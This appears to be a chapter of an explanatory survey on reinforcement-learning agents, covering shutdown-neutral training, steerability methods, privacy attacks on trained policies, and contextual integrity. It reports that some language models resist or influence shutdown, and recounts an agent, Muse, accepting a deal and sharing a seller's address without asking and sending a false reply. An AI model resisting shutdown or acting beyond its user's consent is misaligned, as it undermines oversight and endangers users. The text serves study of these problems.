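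In the first experiments, simple agents moved around small grids, collected coins, and could press a button that delayed shutdown. They learned to score well on both measures. The team published the work in 2025 and called the results "some initial evidence" that the method could work for advanced agents. Thornley's theoretical paper of the same year, *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, gives the argument connecting the preferences to neutrality about shutdown.

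Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, moved from simple agents to neural networks and tested them on grids not seen in training. They used PPO and A2C, two common training methods that adjust the policy directly. In the first version of the paper, Usefulness was 11% higher with PPO and 18% higher with A2C than for agents trained on an ordinary reward. The team also trained language models with the new reward, and a post on the work, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports results for four models that could give something up to influence when shutdown occurred. The share of answers that did so was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than for models trained on a conventional reward, and 17 to 27 points lower in a follow-up test where influencing shutdown brought little gain. More general tests have found that some language models resist shutdown in some situations,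 and new evaluations such as *ShutdownMod* (2026) continue to appear.

An agent's Usefulness score is relative only to agents whose runs were equally long, so a higher score does not mean that the agent collects more coins. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or press the delay button and collect ten coins in five steps. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects ten, while a perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 5.5. Both have a Usefulness of 1, because each collects as many coins as possible in the time it has.

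Thorstad criticises the proposal for this reason. The loss has no upper limit, since the longer run could offer a hundred coins or a thousand. He compares the neutral agent to someone who reasons that he will be better off not paying his taxes whether or not he goes to jail, forgetting that not paying makes jail more likely. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

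The loss might be acceptable if resisting people were the only way an agent could extend its run, but owners would welcome some other ways. A neutral heating controller would have no more incentive to warn residents about its failing battery than to disable its off switch, unless the designer rewarded such warnings separately.

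## Can people direct how an agent pursues its task?

People can redirect a steerable heating controller without retraining it. A household that wants lower gas bills this winter can make the controller give more weight to cost instead of switching it off. The residents can also change the goal, by asking for 21 degrees in the study instead of 18, or the manner of heating, by having the rooms warm gradually so that the pipes don't bang at night.

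An ordinary policy takes only the state as input, so people can't direct how it pursues its task. The designer sets the balance between comfort and gas use in the reward before training, and users can't change it in the trained network. To make the agent steerable, the designer has to add an input for that balance and train the agent under many settings of it.

### Adding the goal to the agent's input

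A goal-conditioned policy, $\pi(a|s,g)$, chooses an action based on the state $s$ and a goal $g$. For the heating controller, $g$ could be the target temperature in the study. The designer varies the target during training and rewards the controller in each run according to how close the room gets to that run's target. Much of what the network learns, such as how fast the house loses heat, applies to every target. After training, a resident only has to enter a number. If training included 17, 19 and 21 degrees, the controller should also work at 20, but it has little basis for handling 30.

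*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known version that Schaul and colleagues published in 2015. This version learns a separate value function for each of several goals, then fits one network to all of them. The network represents the state and the goal as two lists of numbers and combines them by measuring the distance between the lists. This makes sense if the goal is a state the agent can reach, such as a warm study. A balance between comfort and thrift is not a state, so it needs a different method.

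### Adding the balance between goals

For a change of balance, the designer gives the agent a vector reward, with one number for comfort and another for gas, and adds a vector of preference weights $\mathbf{w}$ to the input. The network estimates a vector of action-values, and the agent picks the action with the highest weighted sum:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \; \mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{Q}(s,a',\mathbf{w})$$

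Suppose that heating the house now has a value of 8 for comfort and -5 for gas, while waiting has values of 3 and -1. With equal weights, heating scores $0.5 \times 8 - 0.5 \times 5 = 1.5$ and waiting scores 1, so the controller heats. If a resident moves the weights to 0.3 for comfort and 0.7 for gas, heating scores -1.1 and waiting 0.2, so the controller waits. (In a real controller the four values would also shift a little with the weights, because they depend on what the controller does afterwards.)

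Because of that dependence, the network has to take the weights as input. Abels and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which learns the best action-values for comfort alone and for gas alone and adds them up with the current weights, but it performed poorly. Each set of values is calculated as if the agent will pursue only one objective from then on, so no policy can achieve their weighted sum.

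Abels and colleagues train one network for all weights while the weights keep changing. The network learns from each stored experience twice, once with the current weights $\mathbf{w}$ and once with weights $\mathbf{w}'$ drawn at random from those it has met before. It reduces the error

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\,\big|\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}} - \mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})\big| + \big|\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}'} - \mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w}')\big|\,\Big]$$

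where the target $\mathbf{y}_{\mathbf{w}}$ is the vector reward plus the discounted value of the next state, assuming that the agent continues to act on $\mathbf{w}$. One cold evening can therefore teach the controller about both thrift and comfort, because the room cools at the same rate whatever the residents prefer.

This target is computed as if the current weights were permanent. Like the Q-learning agent that ignores future interruptions, the agent therefore has no incentive to influence what people ask for, but it also won't prepare for a predictable change in the weights.

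The team tested the method in a simulation called Minecart, in which a cart digs up two kinds of ore, sells them and burns fuel. The weights act as prices, and which of seven policies is best depends on those prices. When prices drifted continuously, an agent without the weight input settled on one policy for all prices. Over the last 250,000 steps, its average regret was 0.258 per episode, compared with 0.069 for the network that received the weights.

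Learning from both current and past weights helped most when prices jumped every 50,000 steps. Average regret was then 0.253, compared with 0.347 for a version that learned only from the current weights and forgot its earlier policies. A version that used only randomly drawn weights had a regret of 0.288 because it adapted slowly to new ones. An agent that has spent weeks saving money also has few recent experiences in memory that are useful for comfort. Adding a second memory store, which keeps episodes with widely different returns, reduced regret from 0.253 to 0.180.

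Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019), in *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, let the agent reuse discoveries across preferences. When their method computes the target for weights $\mathbf{w}$, it also considers what the agent would do next under other weights:

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s',a^*,\mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*,\mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a',\,\mathbf{w}'} \; \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s',a',\mathbf{w}')$$

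A controller that learned while pursuing comfort that heating before dawn saves gas can use this immediately when a resident asks it to economise. Yang and colleagues prove that repeated updates of this kind converge to values as good as the best ones for every set of weights, but the proof covers only exact updates, not neural networks.

One test used a dialogue system for restaurant bookings, where some users care more about success and others about a short conversation. The system's success rate rose with the weight on success, while systems trained for a single objective did not respond to the weight. Another test used a branching tree whose fruits contain six nutrients in different amounts, with each fruit the best choice for some set of weights. With 64 fruits, the method scored 0.987 out of 1 for finding the best solutions, and the older update scored 0.914. Both did worse with 128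 fruits. A network that in principle covers every preference may therefore still serve some combinations of preferences badly, and a resident cannot tell whether this applies to her own.

Residents can't select some trade-offs, even with a perfect network. The method uses weighted sums, so no weights will select a policy in a concave part of the Pareto front, such as version D of the heating controller. Residents also can't put a weight on quiet if the designer left noise out of the reward vector.

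The person also has to supply the weights. Yang and colleagues tried to infer them instead, by testing which weights earned the most reward on a new task with a hidden preference. When only protein counted in the fruit task, the agent put 96% of the weight on protein after 15 episodes. In a version of Super Mario with five objectives, the highest weight fell on the right objective in only three of five variants, even after 100 episodes. In one of the other two, only defeating enemies counted, but the agent put 39% of the weight on coins and 23% on enemies.

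### Asking for more or less of a trait

People often know how they want an agent's behaviour to change but can't put numbers on it. For example, someone may want a household robot to walk more softly at night. *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) lets users ask for more or less of a named trait, such as softness or step size.

Their first method begins with developers, who rank short clips of behaviour by each trait. From these rankings, a network learns to give every clip $\tau$ a score $\zeta(\tau,\alpha)$ for trait $\alpha$, so that differences in score match the probability that one clip ranks above another:

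$$\Pr(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2 \,|\, \alpha) = \frac{e^{\zeta(\tau_1,\alpha)}}{e^{\zeta(\tau_1,\alpha)} + e^{\zeta(\tau_2,\alpha)}}$$

A clip that scores one point higher for softness has a 73% chance of ranking as the softer one. Without further labels from people, a second network learns a reward function that takes a list of target scores as input and gives more reward to clips whose scores are closer to the targets. The user then watches the robot walk and asks for "softer" or "less soft", and the system narrows down the target score by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

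The second method replaces the scores with pairs of clips in which one trait differs by a small but noticeable amount. It learns from these pairs and changes the current behaviour by one such step at a time. Developers can add traits more easily this way, but they have to choose the pairs carefully, and what counts as noticeable is subjective.

Either way, the developers do the laborious labelling once, with about 200 clips or pairs for two traits, and later users benefit from it. The agent still has to find a policy for each adjusted reward, which is quicker if it already has a repertoire of skills.

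The team tested the new methods on a walking robot, a robot arm, a car changing lanes and a snake, with 20 target behaviours for each. Successful trials needed an average of 2.5 to 12.2 pieces of feedback, depending on the task and the version of the method. Learning from comparisons between pairs of clips needed 85 to 162 comparisons in three tasks, and reached the target in only 5% of trials with the snake. But given enough comparisons, it reached every target with the car and the walking robot, while versions of the new methods succeeded in 55% to 100% of trials. The researchers judged success by computed measures of each trait, so the results don't show whether users would agree that a walk was soft.

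The methods failed mostly when targets were extreme or hard to combine. When the walker was taking very long steps, one method could not make it walk more softly and repeated the same walk. The car failed to leave more room for the vehicle behind when it was also steering very gently. The first method's scores were still accurate in such cases, so the fault was mainly in the reward function, which has to cover an almost unlimited number of target combinations.

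### Sharing control at every step

All these methods take an instruction and then leave the agent to act. In shared autonomy, the person keeps acting too. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combine the person's input with the agent's judgement at each step. The input becomes part of what the agent observes, so the agent can learn what the person is probably trying to do. The agent then discards the actions it considers too poor and carries out the remaining one that is closest to the person's command $a^h$:

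$$a = \arg\max_{a' \,:\, Q'(s,a') \,\ge\, (1-\alpha)\max_b Q'(s,b)} f(a',a^h)$$

$Q'$ is the action-value measured from the worst action, $f$ is the similarity between two actions, and $\alpha$ is the agent's tolerance for poor commands.

Suppose a resident steers a laundry robot by joystick and commands a hard left turn close to a table. The robot assigns a value of 10 to going straight, 7 to bearing slightly left, 3 to turning hard left and 0 to turning right. With a tolerance of 0.2, an action needs a value of at least 8, so the robot goes straight. With 0.4 the minimum falls to 6, and the robot bears slightly left. With 0.8 it falls to 2, and the robot turns hard left as she commanded. With a tolerance of 1 the robot always obeys her command, and with 0 it uses the command only as evidence of where she wants to go.

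In Reddy and colleagues' main test, a pilot had to land a spacecraft in a video game with help from an agent, the copilot, that could not see the landing site. The copilot alone succeeded in 2.6% of attempts. A simulated pilot with slow reactions succeeded in 15% of attempts alone and crashed in 75%. With the copilot, it succeeded in 28.7% and crashed in 18.6%.

Twelve people then played a somewhat easier version. All of them landed more often and crashed less with the copilot than without it. Players with the copilot landed more often than the copilot alone, but also crashed more often, because a copilot that follows people also follows some of their mistakes. Players found the copilot helpful for avoiding crashes but somewhat inconsistent, and felt that it steadied the craft too much, which slowed the descent.

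In a smaller test, four people had to land a real drone on a pad with its camera pointing at a chosen object. The copilot did not know which object it was. On their own, the people rarely reached the pad. With the copilot, they turned the camera towards the object and then let the copilot fly the drone to the pad.

Shared autonomy requires the person's attention throughout, and what the agent learns may suit only one style of control. One simulated pilot pushed sideways towards the landing site and ignored gravity. It landed in 46% of attempts with a copilot trained on its own style, but never with one trained on a slow pilot. A household robot that had learned how one resident uses a joystick might similarly misinterpret another resident's input.

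### Steering recommendations in ordinary language

Ordinary language asks less of people than weights or joysticks. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *CTRL-Rec*, use it to steer a recommender system. Such systems usually rank items by a weighted sum of signals, such as the probability that a user will click on or like an item. CTRL-Rec adds a term for the user's request $r$:

$$\text{score}(u,i,r) = \sum_k w_k f_k(u,i) + w_{\text{control}}\,v(u,i,r)$$

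The $f_k$ are the usual signals for user $u$ and item $i$, and $v$ estimates how well the item satisfies the request.

A platform may have billions of items, too many for a language model to judge $v$ for each one. Carroll and colleagues therefore had language models invent requests and score films against them, producing 220,000 examples. They used these to train two smaller models, one to turn a request into a list of numbers and the other to do the same for a film, so that multiplying the two lists approximates the score. The system can compute the films' lists in advance, so it only has to compute one new list for each request.

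The team first tested how far requests could move one user's recommendations towards another's. Filters for genre and decade closed much of the gap, and a language model that wrote and revised requests closed 30% to 45% of what remained.

Nineteen users of Letterboxd, a film-rating site, then each spent eight minutes looking for films with the filters alone and eight with filters and written requests. The order varied, and users rated both methods on seven-point scales.

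| Measure | Filters only | Filters and requests | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sense of control | 4.4 | 5.4 | Yes |
| Ease of expressing preferences | 3.2 | 6.2 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with recommendations | 4.9 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Effort | 3.4 | 3.6 | No |
| Films already watched | 15% | 5% | Yes |
| Films marked as interesting | 14% | 16% | No |

Participants made requests that no menu of genres allows. Some named films they had loved, and one looked for something to watch with his partner. Another wrote a detailed request, realised that she didn't want exactly what she had asked for, and saw the value of being vague.

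Carroll and colleagues conclude that users gained control without a loss of engagement, but a study of 19 people could easily have missed a modest drop. The participants were film enthusiasts, some of them personal contacts of the researchers, and most of the films were well known, so the language models' training data probably covered them. The researchers also fixed $w_{\text{control}}$ for everyone, so participants could word a request but not choose how much weight it received. The method scores films one at a time, so it can't handle a request for half comedies and half documentaries. The underlying recommender was not a reinforcement-learning agent, so the study is better evidence for the interface than for any claim about steering a learned policy.

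### Does training for performance weaken steerability?

Language models already accept instructions in words. Reinforcement learning has made many of them better at mathematics by rewarding correct answers, but this reward ignores whether the model also followed the user's instructions. *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) examined how such training affects instruction following. It combined 420 mathematics problems, from primary school to competition level, with one, two or three instructions about the answer, such as to write in Chinese, use no commas or stay under 500 words. A program checked whether the model complied.

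The best of the 23 reasoning models, Qwen3-14B, followed every instruction on only 50.7% of the problems. The instructions also made most models worse at mathematics. Qwen3-14B, for example, solved 71.4% of the problems without them and 64.3% with them.

To find out whether training was responsible, the researchers trained several models themselves. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were the clearest:

| Further training | Followed every instruction (%) | Average mathematics score (%) |
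|---|---|---|
| None | 15.95 | 13.59 |
| Imitating worked solutions | 7.86 | 23.10 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.62 | 32.82 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48 | 28.39 |
| Reinforcement learning with a small format bonus | 14.52 | 24.80 |

The bonus, which rewarded the model for marking off its reasoning from its answer, recovered most of the loss here but did little for models already specialised in mathematics. Some of the other declines are too small to mean much. With reinforcement learning only, Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 10.00% to 9.52%, a difference of two problems out of 420. All the models in this experiment also started low, between 9% and 16%.

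Models followed fewer instructions when they reasoned for longer, and Fu and colleagues suspect this is because long reasoning puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. Since harder problems could cause both longer reasoning and lower compliance, they forced a small model to keep reasoning by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. The more often they did this, the less it complied. They also varied the maximum response length during reinforcement learning. Raising the limit from about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 8,000 reduced the share of problems on which the model followed every instruction from 19.0% to 14.3%, but increased its mathematics score from 28.7% to 39.8%.

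When the instructions were repeated at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B followed every instruction on 59.3% of problems, up from 43.8%, but solved only 63.8% of them, down from 70.0%.

Fu and colleagues call the trade-off inherent, but their comparison of models does not support so strong a claim. Qwen3-14B was the best at following instructions and joint second at solving the problems without them, while some of the weakest solvers also followed the fewest instructions. Training that rewards only correct answers can evidently make a given model less steerable, but a model can be good at both solving problems and following instructions. The models tested were all open, dated from 2025 or earlier and had at most 70 billion parameters, so the percentages are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026. The test also covers only instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas,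 so it would not detect an explanation too difficult for the child who asked for it.

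## What can a reinforcement-learning agent reveal about people?

People steer an agent by telling it what they want, and the agent stores this information. A resident who asks her heating controller for 21 degrees in the study every Thursday also reveals that she works at home that day. The controller collects even more information from the motion sensor, without any input from her. Other people can get this information by four routes.

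| Route | Who could learn something | What they could learn from the heating controller |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The service company's staff, or anyone who breaks into its server | When people moved through the hall |
| Released policy | Anyone who can copy or query the policy, such as the buyer of a second-hand device | The household's usual routine |
| Visible behaviour | A neighbour, a passer-by or a cloud service that relays the commands | Whether the house is probably empty now |
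| Messages | A repair firm, a visitor or another program | Whatever the agent tells them, such as that nobody will be in until six |

Deleting the motion log protects the training data, but private information can still leak by the other routes. Keeping the log in the house may not be enough either, even if each device trains there and sends the company only gradients, the lists of adjustments that would improve the shared network. *Temporal Gradient Inversion for Private Trajectory Reconstruction in Embodied Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack that uses the order in which gradients arrive to reconstruct an agent's observations and actions. The attack recovered the actions almost perfectly and the camera images less accurately, with a typical error of about 11% of the brightness range. It has not yet been extended to training that shuffles the steps or reuses them several times.

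### What the boiler's timetable gives away

Even without the motion log, an observer can draw conclusions from when the boiler runs.

Suppose a burglar thinks there is a 30% chance that a household is regularly out on Tuesday mornings. In cold weather, the controller leaves the boiler off on 90% of Tuesday mornings if the residents are regularly out, and on 20% if they are regularly in. One Tuesday the burglar sees no steam from the flue. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the household is regularly out is now

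$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} \approx 0.66$$

After three such Tuesdays it is 97.5%, assuming the weeks are independent. If the boiler also starts at five each afternoon to warm the house by half past, the burglar can also infer when the residents return. A controller that predicts the residents' movements more accurately reveals more about them through its actions.

### Reading a floor plan from a policy

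A policy can reveal its training environment even to someone who has never seen the agent act there. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How You Act Tells a Lot*, found that an agent trained to cross a grid kept to its old route after they removed all the obstacles, because it had memorised the map.

They then trained agents on 20 small floor plans of 7 by 7 squares and tried to recover the plans. The attacker could query a policy but not look inside it. For each candidate plan, the attacker worked out a policy suited to that plan and counted the positions where it matched the policy under attack. A genetic algorithm kept the best candidates, combined pairs of them and added random changes.

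The attack recovered 95.83% of the squares correctly (about two wrong out of 49) when the agent's policy gave a probability for each action, and 89.55% (about five wrong) when it gave only the chosen action. Random search got 68.55% and 61.31% of the squares right, so much of a plan is easy to guess, but the attack recovered most of the rest.

Pan and colleagues also tried to identify which of several known settings a policy was trained in. They trained their own policies in each setting, then trained a classifier to recognise a policy's training setting from its performance across all of them. The classifier picked the right robot configuration out of six in 81% to 82% of cases. In a driving simulator, it picked the right road surface out of five in 94% of cases. Road friction can reveal the weather or the materials where a policy was trained.

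The attackers already knew a lot, including the reward and the possible actions. In the floor-plan test, they also knew where the goal was and that every wall was one square thick. Pan and colleagues expect a policy that can find its way around unfamiliar buildings to leak much less, because it does not have to memorise any of them. They did not test this, and the ability to generalise would not help the heating controller much, since it is meant to memorise one household's routine.

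### Was this recording in the training data?

In a membership inference attack, somebody who already has a record tries to find out whether a developer trained a model on it. The answer can reveal something the record itself doesn't. If a company trained its controller only in the homes of people recovering from surgery, an attacker who finds that a home's record was used learns that somebody there had an operation.

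To find out whether a photograph was used to train an ordinary image classifier, an attacker can check whether the model is unusually confident about its label. Reinforcement learning has no correct labels, a record is a trajectory that may run to hundreds of steps, and no single output corresponds to one training record. These differences make the attack harder to design. But each step depends on the ones before it, so the order gives the attacker information that separate photographs don't. The attacker can also combine weak clues from many steps, because they all bear on whether the same trajectory was in the training data.

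*Membership Inference Attacks Against Temporally Correlated Data in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gomrokchi, Amin and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that infers whether a trajectory was used to train a policy. The target policies had learned from a fixed set of recordings to move three simulated robots, and the attackers saw only what the finished policy did. They trained similar policies on data they knew, paired each training trajectory with an output trajectory that began in the same state, and taught a classifier to recognise pairs from the same policy. Its accuracy exceeded 84% for single trajectories and 97% for batches.

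The classifier's accuracy fell significantly when the researchers built its training trajectories from shuffled steps. The learning algorithm also shuffles steps before learning from them, yet the trained policy still reproduced patterns that spanned multiple steps. Attacks worked better when episodes were longer. Longer episodes produced better policies, and the researchers think a better policy's behaviour has a more predictable relationship to its training data. However, their attackers could gather practice data by the same process that produced the private data, which an outsider often could not do.

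More recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Membership Inference Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained such models on half of the demonstrations in four sets of simulated tasks, then tried to tell that half from the rest. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the attack ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data (0.5 for guessing).

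For a model called OpenVLA, comparing a single action with the recorded one gave an average AUC of 0.92. For whole trajectories, the attacker did not need the recorded actions. It was enough to give the model the recorded images and instruction and measure how smoothly it moved:

$$s = -\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T} \lVert \hat{a}_t - \hat{a}_{t-1} \rVert$$

Here $\hat{a}_t$ is the model's action at step $t$ and $T$ is the number of steps. The model moved more smoothly through scenes from its training data, and this score alone reached an average AUC of 0.999. These models learned by repeatedly imitating a small set of demonstrations, not from rewards, so the figures may not apply to reinforcement learning.

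A model trained by reinforcement learning may reveal less about its training data than one trained to imitate examples. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) describes a case study that placed 64 known mathematics problems among a language model's 640 training prompts and held back another 64 for comparison. It was far harder to tell which problems had been used after reinforcement learning than after training on worked solutions. A reward for correct answers does not require the model to reproduce any particular solution, so attacks that measure the probability the model assigns to a solution had little signal to use. But this is one small experiment, and *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) notes that auditors can already detect traces of specific prompts in models trained with reinforcement learning.

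### Working out what people want

A policy also contains information about the reward, which may be the most personal part of the problem. If a controller heats the back bedroom at three every morning despite the cost, somebody in that room probably needs warmth at night. Inverse reinforcement learning makes such inferences systematically by searching for a reward under which the observed policy would be optimal.

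Prakash, Paruchuri and colleagues (2021), in *How Private Is Your RL Policy?*, tested whether privacy noise prevents an attacker from reconstructing an agent's reward. They trained agents on 24 small grid maps with eight algorithms that add noise for differential privacy. They tested eight values of the privacy parameter from 0.1 to 10, plus training without noise, and repeated each experiment ten times. The attacker used the map's dynamics and the finished policy to reconstruct the reward.

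Prakash and colleagues found that the reconstruction did not get steadily worse as epsilon shrank, although it should have if the noise hid the reward. The error was similar even without noise. This may be because their guarantee hides only small differences between reward functions. An agent that performs well still has to head for the places that people value, and anyone with its policy can see where it goes.

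However, the experiment does not establish how much of the reward leaked. Some reconstructions clearly showed a row of obstacles or the most rewarding squares, while others marked dead ends as valuable. For the neural-network agents, the standard deviation of the noise rose from 1 at an epsilon of 10 to 94,229 at an epsilon of 0.1. That much noise should ruin a policy and any reconstruction based on it, so the flat results may be partly because the error measure could not tell good reconstructions from bad ones.

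### Privacy as appropriate sharing

The heating controller could do most of its work without sending anyone a message, but an assistant that books appointments or sells furniture has to disclose some information about its user. It would be useless if it had to keep everything secret.

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity suits such agents better. As *Capable but Careless* (2026) summarises it, privacy is the appropriate flow of information, and a flow violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the context in which the information was shared. A flow has five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the transmission principle, which covers the purpose and conditions of sharing.

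Changing one of them can turn a proper flow into a violation. A resident may be glad for the controller to tell a heating engineer that the house will be empty on Friday, so that the engineer can arrange another day. Sending the same message to a stranger would be dangerous. The engineer would also break the norm by passing it on to a company that sells burglar alarms, even if the company meant no harm.

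*Contextual Agent Security* (Bagdasaryan, 2025) points out that older computer systems acted in few contexts, so fixed rules and requests for confirmation were usually good enough. An agent that can delete email needs more than permission to delete, because whether deleting a message is right depends on its content and the user's purpose. The theory is difficult to apply, though. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), an agent may carry one instruction across several services at once, and researchers disagree about whether the theory needs revision or only a new way of applying it.

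Language models have often judged such information flows badly. Mireshghallah (2025), in *What Does It Mean for Agentic AI to Preserve Privacy?*, reports that GPT-4 leaked confidential information in 22% of test scenarios with several parties, compared with 95% for GPT-3.5. Both models are now old. In half of the violations, the model had explicitly acknowledged the privacy requirement. When models had access to a lasting store of personal data, leakage rose from 0% to 20% over 50 queries.

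### The keyboard sale

In September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's new agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Muse agreed a deal without telling him and gave the buyer his home address. According to the screenshots described in NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap*, the buyer arrived at about 9:15 in the evening. At 9:27 an automatic reply falsely said that Robb was there, and the buyer left at 9:38. Robb found out later that night, when Muse told him.

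Meta said that Robb had given permission. According to an Associated Press report that the Utah news outlet KSL carried in October, he had chosen "always allow" when he first gave Muse access to his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address in a template for replies to buyers. Robb had assumed that Muse would still check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. Muse also seemed to suggest that he would accept $100 less than his minimum price for another item, which Meta acknowledged was an error.

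Both accounts of the permission can be true. Sellers commonly give buyers their address, so the recipient and the type of information were normal in this context. Robb objected that he should have agreed to the meeting first. "Always allow" gave Muse access but did not express that condition.

The false reply was a separate fault, and correcting it would not have solved the privacy problem, because "He isn't home" would have told a stranger that Robb was out. An agent can also expose people other than its user. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech told the Associated Press that an agent that reads someone's inbox also reads messages from friends and family who never agreed to that.

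Muse runs on a large language model, and the news accounts do not link its mistakes to reinforcement learning. The case is evidence about the risks of agents that act for people, however they were trained.

Google Research's *Open and Emergent Problems in Agentic Privacy and Security*, published on 5 October 2026, is inspired by contextual integrity and groups the open problems into system, model and user levels. The keyboard sale could raise problems at all three levels. The permission system could not make access depend on Robb's agreement to a meeting, the model did not detect that it should ask, and Robb misunderstood what he had allowed.

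The survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026) finds no existing way to state a privacy policy for an agent's entire workflow and guarantee its enforcement. Other open problems include limiting the data an agent reads to what the task needs, getting it to follow norms reliably, and vetting its add-on components.

### Training a model to keep things back

Reinforcement learning can teach an agent what to disclose. In *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning*, Lan, Inan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write 729 examples in which an assistant has to complete a task, such as booking a restaurant for a private event. Each example mixes information the task requires, such as the date and number of guests, with information the assistant should withhold, such as the user's medical history. The researchers used 590 for training, 66 for choosing the best version of each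 model, and 73 for the final test.

The model first reasons about what it should share and then writes its message. It gets a reward of $-1$ if it ignores this format. Otherwise the reward is

$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|} - \frac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|}$$

where $A$ is the set of required keywords, $D$ is the set of restricted ones, and "present" marks those that appear in the message. Suppose there are three required keywords and two restricted ones. A message with all three required keywords and one restricted keyword earns $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Sharing everything earns 0 and so does sharing nothing, so the model can do well only by telling the two kinds of information apart.

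Lan and colleagues trained the models with group relative policy optimisation. The table gives the percentage of test cases in which each model succeeded before and after training.

| Model | Withheld everything restricted | Included everything required | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.5 → 59.4 | 35.9 → 43.7 | 4.7 → 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.2 → 57.8 | 53.1 → 51.6 | 12.5 → 28.1 |
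| Qwen2.5-7B | 46.9 → 75.0 | 62.5 → 67.2 | 29.7 → 48.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 51.6 → 78.1 | 67.2 → 64.1 | 37.5 → 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.9 → 79.7 | 64.3 → 79.7 | 38.1 → 62.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 38.8 → 89.1 | 67.3 → 82.8 | 24.5 → 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 29.7 → 75.0 | 73.4 → 60.1 | 18.7 → 46.9 |

Every model withheld more information and completed more tasks without a leak. Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-14B also shared less of the required information, but each decline amounts to only one or two test cases. The 13-point decline for the DeepSeek model, which had specialised in reasoning, is harder to dismiss. Part of that model's large gain in privacy came from leaving out information the recipient needed.

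The improvement carried over to PrivacyLens, a test with human annotations and longer, more realistic tasks. Before training, 52.4% of Qwen2.5-7B's helpful responses leaked sensitive information. A prompt that told the model to reason about contextual integrity reduced this to 45.7%, and training reduced it to 33.9%. Average helpfulness rose slightly, from 1.99 to 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 3.

Lan and colleagues also varied the weights on the two parts of the reward. More weight on restricted information generally reduced leakage, and more weight on required information generally made the model more useful, but the pattern was uneven. In their own test, halving the weight on restricted information gave better results for both withholding and completeness than equal weights did.

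The reward matches keywords, so it could miss a leak that is worded differently. A message that the residents "fly back on Sunday" reveals that the house is empty without using the word "empty". GPT-4 also decided what counted as restricted, whereas real norms differ between people and situations. For example, a restaurant should know about a guest's nut allergy but not the rest of her medical history.

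The reward also checks only the final message. *AgentSCOPE* (2026) tested seven models on tasks with several stages and found that the vast majority of privacy violations occurred before the final output. An assistant could therefore pass the user's whole medical file to a search tool and still be rewarded for sending the restaurant a booking message that discloses nothing unnecessary.

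## How can training protect privacy, and what does protection cost?

A reward can train an assistant to leave a medical history out of a booking message, but it doesn't limit what somebody could work out about the people in the training data. Differential privacy sets such a limit by adding noise to the learning process.

### What differential privacy promises

Suppose a service company trains a heating policy on the records of many households. Let $D$ be those records, and let $D'$ be the same records with one household's data replaced. A randomised algorithm $M$ is differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible outputs,

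$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

This means the company would have been almost as likely to release the same result if this household had supplied quite different data. When $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, the two probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.105. The limit is 2.7 when $\varepsilon$ is 1 and about 22,000 when it is 10. The term $\delta$ allows a small probability that the bound fails, and is 0 in the strictest version.

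The burglar might think there is a 30% chance that a household is regularly out on Tuesday mornings. If the company trained its policy with an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, the household's data can raise his estimate to at most 32%. With an $\varepsilon$ of 1, the limit is 54%. These limits hold even if he has every other household's records and unlimited computing power. But they cover only what this household's own data add. If the policy shows that most nurses in the town work nights, he can apply that to a nurse whose data the company never had.

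The simplest way to meet the definition is to add random noise to a count before publishing it. A household that makes one visit can change a count of visits by at most 1. The company draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off exponentially on both sides. If the distribution's scale is $1/\varepsilon$, moving the true count by 1 changes the probability of any published number by a factor of at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. The noise then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$, or about 14 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1.

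### When the action depends on the person

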